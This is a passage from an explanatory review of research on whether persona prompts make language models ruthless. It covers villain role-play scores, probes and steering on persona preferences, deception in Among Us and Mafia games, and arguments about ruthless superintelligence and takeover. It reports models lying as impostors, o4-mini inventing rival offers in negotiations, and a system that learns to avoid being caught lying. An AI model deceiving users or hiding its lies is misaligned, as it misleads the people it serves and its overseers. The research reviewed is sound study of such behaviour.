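out of 6.37 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from less posturing and less conventional violence. The games still grew more tense over time. On the final day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation plan, compared with 11.1 with the original prompt.

These results show that a model's escalation depends on the setup, but they don't establish which part of the setup matters most. Asking for de-escalation strategies gives the model something close to a new objective, yet lowering the temperature, which doesn't, worked almost as well. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their original goals, so the versions that escalated less may have managed the crisis better or may have attempted less.

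League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of these influences. It would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary only whether players choose moves from a list and whether the game assigns them a goal. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. Also varying whether a leader has President Alpha's or Premier Beta's personality, while keeping the weapons and role the same, would raise the number of conditions from four to eight. At 40 runs each, that would be 320 games.

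## What models do when the assigned character is a villain

The president and premier in the nuclear games were described as fairly ordinary politicians. In other experiments, the model plays someone openly cruel, deceitful or hungry for power, which shows how ruthlessly it will act when the role demands it. A model may portray such a character convincingly, prefer what the character would prefer, or deceive another player without doing the other two.

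### Portraying a villain

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how convincingly leading models play fictional characters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, are virtuous and selfless. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without being malicious, and villains, such as the sadistic young king Joffrey Baratheon, actively try to harm others. The test used 200 characters from each level. Each prompt told the model it was an expert actor, then described the character's personality and the scene.

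An LLM judge listed the places where the performance didn't fit the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. If *D* is the sum of these deductions, $D_m$ is the largest one and *T* is the number of times the character speaks, the score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

The last term compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long dialogue. In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to get into a paranoid king's tower. GLM-4.6's portrayal of Maeve had one lapse of severity 4, so it scored 5 − 2 − 0.4 = 2.6 before the bonus for length. Claude Opus 4.1's portrayal had lapses of severity 5 and 3, so it scored 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5 before the bonus.

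| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.98 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 3.19 | 2.81 | 2.69 |

The rows for individual models show results without step-by-step reasoning, but using it made little difference. Most of the decline comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, so models already struggle to play characters who are selfish but not malicious. Models that people like to chat with were not reliably better at playing villains. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first place on Arena, a public chatbot ranking, but came 14th out of 18 at playing villains.

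Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness, but they didn't compare any model before and after that training. They single out the Claude models as strongly affected, yet Grok 4 Fast lost almost as much between paragons and villains (0.72 points) as Claude Opus 4.1 did (0.75). The scoring formula may also contribute to the decline because it adds points for each turn of dialogue. The average gap of 0.59 points equals about four turns, so if the villains had fewer lines than the heroes, they would score lower even with equally good acting.

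The results for individual traits are less clear than the paper's summary of them. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.55 for hypocritical characters, 3.54 for deceitful ones and 3.52 for selfish ones, compared with 3.33 for arrogant ones. Yi and colleagues describe ambition as another of the easier motives, but ambitious villains had a penalty of 3.51, about the same as selfish ones. Manipulative villains (3.39) and cruel ones (3.33) had lower penalties, and loyal villains had the highest of all (3.74). Each character has several traits, and only 26 of the villains were deceitful and 23 loyal, so these figures are weak evidence that deceit is especially hard for models to play.

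According to Yi and colleagues, models playing villains often fail by replacing scheming with open aggression. Claude's Maeve called the king an "arrogant fool", and he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 kept the scene as a battle of wits. Open aggression is more hostile than scheming but less deceptive, so a count of threats and insults could make a model look more ruthless when it is playing a ruthless character badly.

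All of this measures how well models act out a role. When Maeve lies to the king, the reader knows she is lying and nobody relies on what she says, but a user who gets a false answer about whether two medicines are safe together could be hurt. A model's skill at playing villains doesn't necessarily show whether it will mislead users. Models can also mislead people without any persona, as o4-mini did when it invented alternative offers in house negotiations.

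### Preferring what a villain prefers

Choosing between tasks is a step closer to actual behaviour than writing a line of dialogue. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used the choices to estimate a utility μ for each task, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. The method works much like the TrueSkill ratings in the PERIL tournaments, with tasks in place of players.

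The researchers repeated this for the default Assistant, with no persona prompt, and for six characters. One, a "strategist", is "consumed by the pursuit of influence and control" and despises servile work such as helping with homework. Another, Damien Kross, is evil and enjoys other people's suffering. The rest were a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

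The evil character's utilities were almost unrelated to the Assistant's (correlation −0.15), not opposed to them. The other five characters, including the strategist, all had positive correlations with the Assistant, of at most about 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in utilities, so the power-seeking persona changed the model's preferences a great deal without reversing them.

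The strategist's preferences correlated most strongly with the mathematician's (0.51). Among the more reliably measured tasks, its three favourites were a programming problem that called for a fast solution, a puzzle about choosing between two boxes, and extracting login details from a text. Its three least favourites were explaining how rising seas affect coasts, planning a healthy diet, and writing an essay on communication in relationships. These are only six tasks, but they suggest a taste for intellectual contests more than for harm. The strategist's prompt also listed the kinds of work it liked and disliked, so much of the change is the model following instructions. Because the prompt combined outthinking opponents with dominating them, the overlap with the mathematician can't be traced to either one.

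### What the internal measurements add

A model could choose harmful tasks in character simply because the prompt calls for them, with no deeper change in how it evaluates them. To look for such a change, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations *x*:

$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b$$

The probe's weights *w* were chosen so that its output predicted the Assistant's utilities. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured utilities.

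They then gave the model pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each followed by a reply that carried out the request. The probe's score for the harmful version was 4.52 points lower than for the harmless one under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A second probe, which used a separate model's representation of the same text, still gave the harmful version a lower score under the evil persona, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

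The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose the first task about 95% of the time when the direction was added for that task and about 5% of the time when it was subtracted. This could even make the evil character choose a harmless task. The results fit the persona selection model, in which different characters share much of the same machinery. They also suggest that a villain persona can change what the model treats as worth choosing, as well as how it talks.

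The evidence for shared machinery is much stronger for Gemma than for the other main model, Qwen-3.5-122B. In Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks but didn't reverse it, and the researchers couldn't control choices in the same way. When they trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the Assistant probe's predictions were almost unrelated to the sadist's preferences (−0.10). Even in Gemma, the probe's predictions correlated at only 0.24 with the evil character's utilities.

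When a model chooses to write a threatening letter over a diet plan, its preference reveals something about the character it is playing, but the model hasn't threatened anyone to get its way.

### Games that assign someone to deceive

Hidden-role games involve deceiving another player, although that player is usually another model. In Among Us, most players are crewmates on a spaceship with chores to finish. A few are secretly impostors who try to kill the crew without getting caught. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to throw out.

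*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the game and gave the models only the rules, with no personalities or examples of lying. An LLM judge scored each step of 400 games between Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 for lying and deception. Impostors often lied, but crewmates almost never did. A wider range of models shows the same difference. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used games with seven open models, including Llama 3.3, but crewmates lied so rarely that all 1,616 of its examples of lying crewmates came from telling a model to assert a particular falsehood.

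The impostor role clearly raises deception, but this is weak evidence of a general willingness to deceive, because the game requires impostors to deceive and usually gives crewmates nothing to gain from lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say that the game measures the ability to deceive, not the propensity. Payne's nuclear games come closer to measuring propensity, because the models playing leaders often announced one move and made another, although no rule required it.

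A villain role may also have little effect on how a weaker model speaks. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2. About 98% of impostors' speech and 99% of crewmates' speech was attempts to direct other players, such as proposing where to go next. Statements of fact, including denials and alibis, made up 1.7% of impostors' speech and 0.5% of crewmates'. The study classed 91.2% of deceptive remarks as equivocation (vague or evasive speech) and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. But its published categories don't include honest speech, so it may have counted some harmless vagueness as equivocation. No type of deception predicted who won.

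### Whether abler models deceive better

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also had 18 models play 2,054 games and rated them with Elo, the system used in chess. If $R_i$ is an impostor's rating and $R_c$ is the crewmates' average, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, an impostor rated 100 points above the crew should win about 64% of the time. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings as impostors than most other models, but they were no better as crewmates. The researchers conclude that AI progress is improving deception more than the ability to detect it. But this "deception Elo" depends only on who won, so a model can earn a high rating without lying well, by killing efficiently or surviving until time runs out.

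Mini-Mafia separates lying from the other skills more cleanly. In this game, which Costa and Vicente (2025) introduced in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, a detective knows who the mafioso is, and a villager has to decide which of them to believe. The mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d)$$

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at revealing the truth and *v* is how well the villager tells them apart. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the mafioso won 35.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap *m* − *d* of about −0.6 when *v* is 1. With a villager twice as perceptive, the same liar would win only 23% of the time.

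As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about the same as guessing, so the same lie would look far more skilful against Claude. After separating the three skills, Costa and Vicente found that larger models were not uniformly better.

A model can be hard to catch without being good at deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and guess who the mafia were. It did worse on 35 games played by GPT-4o than on games played by people, and Kao concludes that the models deceive more effectively than people do. But if all the GPT-4o players write in much the same way, the mafia among them would be hard to spot even if they were bad at lying.

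*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found large differences between models. In the study, 12 models played 1,152 games of a version of Among Us built in the video game Minecraft. Impostors' win rates ranged from 36.5% for the two weakest models to 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 96 games as impostor, so that gap is too large to be chance. Models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), which suggests that general ability at the game explains much of the difference. In a related set of games, 98 of the crewmates' 105 wins came from finishing their chores rather than catching impostors.

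The software around a model can affect results as much as the model itself. Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini play both the impostors and the crewmates. When they changed how the crewmates remembered events and planned, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%.

The three best impostors pretended to do chores 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Every model had the same role and the same incentive to pretend, so the weaker ones may have failed to come up with the tactic or to carry it out, rather than being less willing to deceive. In the related games, pretending more often had almost no relationship with winning (−0.07). Ahn and colleagues warn that some of what they count as deception may just be competent play.

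## Whether human-written text links competence with ruthlessness

The association hypothesis concerns prompts that specify only skill, unlike villain prompts, which specify cruelty outright. Under the persona selection model, its truth depends partly on whether human writers tend to portray skilled people as ruthless.

### Clever villains and villainous clever people

The question comes down to comparing two probabilities:

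$$P(\text{ruthless} \mid \text{competent}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{ruthless})$$

The first is the share of competent characters who are ruthless, and the second is the share of all characters who are. Competence is a sign of ruthlessness only if the first is larger. Here is an invented library of 1,000 characters:

| | Ruthless | Not ruthless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 350 | 400 |
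| Not competent | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the ruthless characters are competent, so a reader who recalls the villains will remember plenty of clever ones. But only 50 of the 400 competent characters are ruthless, or 12.5%, compared with 10% of all characters. A model that had learned these proportions exactly would make a competent character ruthless slightly more often than average, but it would still make most competent characters decent.

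Bayes' rule shows why memorable villains are a poor guide. With *R* for ruthless and *C* for competent,

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R)} = \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C)}$$

In the example, both sides equal 1.25. Someone who reasons from famous villains considers only P(*C* | *R*), the share of villains who are competent, and ignores P(*C*), the share of all characters who are competent. If 90% of villains and 90% of all other characters are competent, the ratio is 1, and knowing that a character is competent doesn't change the probability that they are ruthless.

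The formula also limits how strong the link can be. At most 100% of villains can be competent, so the ratio can't exceed 1/P(*C*). If 80% of all characters and every villain were competent, learning that a character is competent would raise the probability that the character is ruthless only from 10% to 12.5%.

Ruthlessness can be much more common in a narrower role. Suppose ten of the 400 competent characters are warlords, and eight of those ten are ruthless. Then 80% of competent warlords are ruthless, compared with 12.5% of all competent characters. Excluding the warlords lowers the overall rate only slightly, to 42 out of 390, or 10.8%. A model could therefore turn violent when playing a "brilliant warlord" without having learned any general link between brilliance and violence. To find out whether brilliance makes the model more violent, a researcher would have to compare the brilliant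 warlord with an ordinary one.

Because a prompt conveys competence only through words, two prompts that claim the same skill can also suggest different kinds of people. "Expert" and "mastermind" both imply ability, but "mastermind" probably appears more often in stories about crime.

### Ratings of 2,000 fictional characters

The largest relevant dataset comes from an online quiz that matches people with fictional characters and then invites them to rate the characters. Raters place each character on a 101-point slider between two opposites, such as kind and cruel. *Buffy versus Bella* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 72 million of these ratings, covering 2,000 characters from 341 stories and 464 pairs of traits.

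In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to look for the basic types of character, an approach they call archetypometrics. They found six main dimensions, each named after a pair of opposites. The three most important are fool–hero, angel–demon and traditionalist–adventurer, and the others are lone wolf–diva, outcast–sophisticate and brute–geek. Zhang, Prama and colleagues (2026) report in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* that the six together account for 74.6% of the variation.

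The first two dimensions seem well suited to this question. The fool–hero dimension runs from incompetence to ability, so "hero" here mostly means capable. The angel–demon dimension runs from virtue to corruption. The two dimensions are at right angles, but fiction may still link competence with ruthlessness.

That conclusion would be a mistake, because the method puts the dimensions at right angles whatever the ratings are. Singular value decomposition, the technique behind archetypometrics, finds the direction along which characters differ most. It then finds the direction that captures most of the remaining differences while staying at right angles to the first, and so on. If $h_i$ is character *i*'s position on the fool–hero dimension and $d_i$ is its position on angel–demon, the technique guarantees that

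$$\sum_i h_i d_i = 0$$

When the average position on either dimension is zero, this means that the correlation between them is zero as well.

Individual traits can still be correlated. Suppose that ratings of competence, *c*, depend only on the first dimension, while ratings of cruelty, *r*, depend mostly on the second and slightly on the first:

$$c = h, \qquad r = -0.3h + 0.95d$$

If *h* and *d* are uncorrelated and equally spread out, competence and cruelty have a correlation of about −0.3, so competent characters tend to be kinder. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the correlation +0.3, while the dimensions stay at right angles. The archetypes make an extreme link unlikely, because if competence and cruelty almost always went together, one dimension would have captured both and there would be no separate hero and demon.

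*Representation and Archetypes in Fictional Media*, a student project that used the same ratings, shows how much the dimensions depend on the analysis. It applied a closely related technique to 2,125 characters and interpreted the first five dimensions as good–bad, serious–silly, bland–cool, refined–rough and smart–strong, none of which is simply competence. The students also sorted the characters into six groups. The five traits that best defined the most villainous group were closed-mindedness, authoritarianism, being an antagonist, cruelty and soullessness. None of these concerns ability, as one would expect if villains were about as competent as other people. When the characters were split into only two groups, Batman's allies were in one and his enemies in the other, but Batman was grouped with his enemies. Raters therefore described the personality of at least one very capable hero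 much like a villain's.

A direct test would correlate the original ratings instead of using the archetypes. The 464 pairs include competent–incompetent, kind–cruel and transparent–Machiavellian, and the data are public. A researcher could also calculate the conditional probability, as the share of the most competent characters who are also among the cruellest.

Even that test would describe the characters people rated, not the text that models train on. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Ousiometrics* for studies of word meaning, which usually give every word the same weight. They compare it to surveying a forest by giving the rarest tree species as much weight as the most common. The quiz data similarly count Macbeth and a minor sitcom character once each, though far more people have written about Macbeth. Most text about surgeons and engineers also isn't about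 fictional characters.

The link between competence and ruthlessness also depends on genre. Zhang and colleagues found that the six main characters of *Friends* hardly differ on the angel–demon dimension, because all of them are sympathetic. Within that cast, competence therefore couldn't be a sign of ruthlessness. A prompt that reads like the start of a sitcom should bring out different associations from one that reads like a spy thriller, even if both call the character brilliant.

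Ratings of single words provide some indirect evidence. Dodds and colleagues discuss two large studies in which people rated English words for pleasantness and for dominance, defined as power, control and influence. The ratings correlated at about 0.72 across nearly 14,000 words in one study and 0.49 across more than 20,000 in the other. Words that suggest power thus tend to be pleasant, which counts against a general association between power and menace. But power isn't the same as competence, and a rating of an isolated word doesn't show how writers use it to describe people.

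### Competent protagonists are slightly warmer

*What makes for an enjoyable protagonist?* (Rosenbusch, 2026) measured the two traits separately, using GPT-4.1-mini to score the main characters of 2,858 films and series from their scripts. For each trait, the model listed things the character said or did, typically around 200, then rated each one and averaged the ratings. Slapping someone, for example, would count as minus two points for warmth. In a check of 100 ratings, the model's scores correlated with a human's at 0.83.

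Warmth and competence were positively correlated (0.289) among film protagonists, so more competent protagonists appear less likely to be cold. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 6% of protagonists with above-average competence would be among the coldest tenth, compared with about 14% of those with below-average competence.

However, coldness is much milder than ruthlessness. Rosenbusch's examples of cold behaviour include boasting and rejecting someone. The same model also scored both traits from the same script, so a good general impression of a character could have raised both scores.

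The larger problem is that a study of protagonists leaves out most villains. If every villain in a set of films were brilliant and every hero merely capable, competence would be a sign of villainy across the whole cast, but warmth and competence could still be positively correlated among the heroes.

Writers' choice of characters could also hide part of a positive link between warmth and competence. Rosenbusch cites research in which people liked cold characters who made up for their coldness with competence. If writers avoid leads who are both cold and inept, they leave out some of the characters who would strengthen the correlation.

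### Judgments of real people

Much of the text that models train on describes real people, and psychologists have studied how people judge one another on these same two traits. In the stereotype content model, set out in 2002 by the social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge a group by whether its intentions seem good (warmth) and whether it seems able to carry them out (competence). A group seems competent if it has high status, and cold if it competes with others for money or influence.

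As a result, people have mixed views of many groups. They often describe the elderly as warm but incompetent, and the rich as competent but cold. If writers share these stereotypes, the effect of a prompt should depend on which competent group it names. "You are a Wall Street trader" would suggest skill and coldness, while "You are a nurse" would suggest skill and kindness. However, coldness is less extreme than ruthlessness, and a stereotype about a group is only a tendency.

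Psychologists have also found that the relationship between perceived competence and warmth can reverse depending on how people make the judgment. When people judge one person, a good impression of one trait tends to improve their impression of the other (the halo effect). When they compare two people or groups and one seems more competent, they often judge the other to be warmer (compensation). A persona prompt describes one character, so the halo effect might lead a model to make an expert kinder. A negotiation or crisis game adds an opponent, and writing about rivals may contain more compensation. Nobody has established that models follow this pattern, but the possibility is a reason to test an expert persona both alone and against a rival.

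Researchers can look for such associations in text with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. One method, called semantic projection, measures where a word falls on a line between two opposites. If $v_w$ is the list of numbers for the word *w*, its score for kindness is

$$s(w) = \frac{v_w \cdot (v_{\text{kind}} - v_{\text{cruel}})}{\lVert v_{\text{kind}} - v_{\text{cruel}} \rVert}$$

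According to Dodds and colleagues, earlier work found that this method recovers human judgments of features such as size and wealth. Researchers could score many job titles for kindness and competence, then check whether jobs that score higher on competence score lower on kindness. But the scores would reflect which words appear in similar contexts, so "detective" could get a low kindness score because detectives investigate cruel people.

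Real people show little connection between intelligence and ruthlessness. Meta-analyses of intelligence and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) have generally found correlations close to zero. In a sample of 493 people, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "agreeableness"?*, found a barely positive correlation between IQ and some aspects of agreeableness. They measured trust, compassion and empathy with statements such as "I am sensitive to other people's needs." Writing about people could still contain a false stereotype that teaches a model a link that doesn't exist.

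### How models describe themselves

The character ratings also provide a way to study what models have learned. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate their own usual behavior on the same 464 pairs of traits. Each pair had a separate prompt, so an earlier answer couldn't influence a later one. The researchers then placed the models on the dimensions they had derived from fictional characters. They mention both of the relevant scores for eight models:

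| Model | Fool (−) to hero (+) | Angel (−) to demon (+) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.91 | −4.31 |
| GPT-5.0 | 3.25 | −4.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.11 | −4.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.27 | −1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.92 | −2.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.34 | −0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.16 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −1.62 | 1.64 |

Across these eight models, the two scores correlate at about −0.96. The models that describe themselves as most capable also describe themselves as most virtuous, and none describes itself as a clever villain. GPT-5.0's closest fictional matches include Data, the ethical android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Qwen2.5-32B, whose self-ratings leaned towards "traitorous" and "genocidal", resembles Theon Greyjoy, an insecure traitor from *Game of Thrones*.

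The simplest explanation is that some models describe themselves more favorably than others, which would raise their scores for both ability and virtue. Training would encourage such self-descriptions. Prama and colleagues also searched developers' published documents for traits, and the most common included knowledgeable (26 mentions), competent (25), obedient (25) and transparent as opposed to Machiavellian (18). A model that learned to describe itself in these terms would associate skill with good character even if nothing in pretraining linked the two.

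The self-ratings suggest that some models have learned which traits people associate with each other. Prama and colleagues predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the correlations between traits in human ratings of fictional characters. For the closed models, the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. Open models were much less consistent, so some of their fool and demon scores may be noise.

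A self-rating also isn't conduct. Prama and colleagues point out that models claim to be precise but make up facts, and claim to be kind but flatter users. The ratings describe the default Assistant, too, and a persona prompt asks the model to be someone else. A more direct test would use a pretrained model without post-training and compare how likely it is to continue a story with a ruthless act when the character is skilled and when the text doesn't mention skill:

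$$\Delta = \log P(\text{ruthless act} \mid \text{skilled } X) - \log P(\text{ruthless act} \mid X)$$

Here *X* is a role such as surgeon, trader or warlord. A positive value across many ordinary roles would support the association hypothesis, while a positive value only for warlords and traders would mean the link depends on the role. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether that training weakened the link.

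### Ruthlessness without imitation

Some researchers think the most dangerous kind of ruthlessness won't come from human writing. The best-known recent version of this view is in Byrnes (2026), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work.

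One way a model can gain abilities is by imitation. It learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes believes that current language models get their abilities almost entirely this way, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

The other is consequentialism, by which Byrnes means searching for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work like this. In simplified form, such a system chooses

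$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

where *a* is an action and *U* measures how well the outcome meets the objective. Harm to other people has no effect on the choice unless it changes *U*. Byrnes argues that this can turn even a harmless aim into a dangerous one. A system that loses reward when someone catches it lying, for example, learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that language models cannot go far beyond human knowledge without consequentialism. If they keep relying on imitation, developers will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. Either way, Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone finds a new way to prevent it.

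Unlike the association hypothesis, Byrnes's view predicts that ruthlessness depends mainly on how developers trained a system and what goal it pursues. Telling a model that it is an expert changes whom it imitates, but doesn't make it search for the best outcome. If Byrnes is right, a model playing a cheerful shop assistant could be as ruthless as one playing a master strategist, given a strong enough incentive.

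Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, also distinguish imitators from systems that plan for long-term goals, and consider only the planners a serious extinction risk. They argue that no human has ever taken control of all humanity, and that very few people who did so would accept human extinction. An AI that did both would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human.

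They also answer what they call the character destiny argument, which resembles the association hypothesis. They trace it to the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought it plausible but not likely. In this argument, an imitator comes to treat its own past actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories often end with the AI destroying humanity, so the imitator does the same to continue the story.

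Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would normally have no reason to think it was in such a story, unless someone deliberately started one. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character takes over the world but doesn't know how to do it.

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that an imitator might find it simpler to learn "achieve the goal optimally" than "achieve the goal as a human would", and the optimal way might include seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter object that this mixes two ideas of competence. Competent people in the training data do careful, sensible work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper. None of them takes over the world to make sure the paper gets finished, so a model that learned competence from human examples would learn the careful, sensible kind.

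These arguments are less reassuring about ordinary ruthlessness. A human author can't write a working plan for world domination but can easily write a convincing lie or threat, and a model playing a cunning negotiator needs only that much skill to mislead someone about a rival offer. A persona prompt is also a deliberate attempt to start a particular story, the only case in which Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator might think it is in one.

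A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so the claim that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation may not stay true. If it stops being true, Byrnes has less reason to think that language models aren't ruthless by default.

Other readers questioned whether imitation and ruthless optimization are the only options. People pursue long-term goals, and most aren't sociopaths. They also learn from surprises and interpret new experiences in light of their existing values. An AI that began with a decent character might do the same, especially if developers kept reinforcing that character as it learned.

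Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to develop new sciences. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that only a test of results could stop errors from piling up. As the models trained on more of their own discoveries, the influence of human text would fade and the objective behind that test would come to matter more. One reader replied that developers could keep character training as a fixed part of the process, and thought it more likely than not that the result would be "nice AIs". Byrnes's reply assumes that the objective would eventually outweigh such training, but whether that would happen, and how quickly, is an empirical question.
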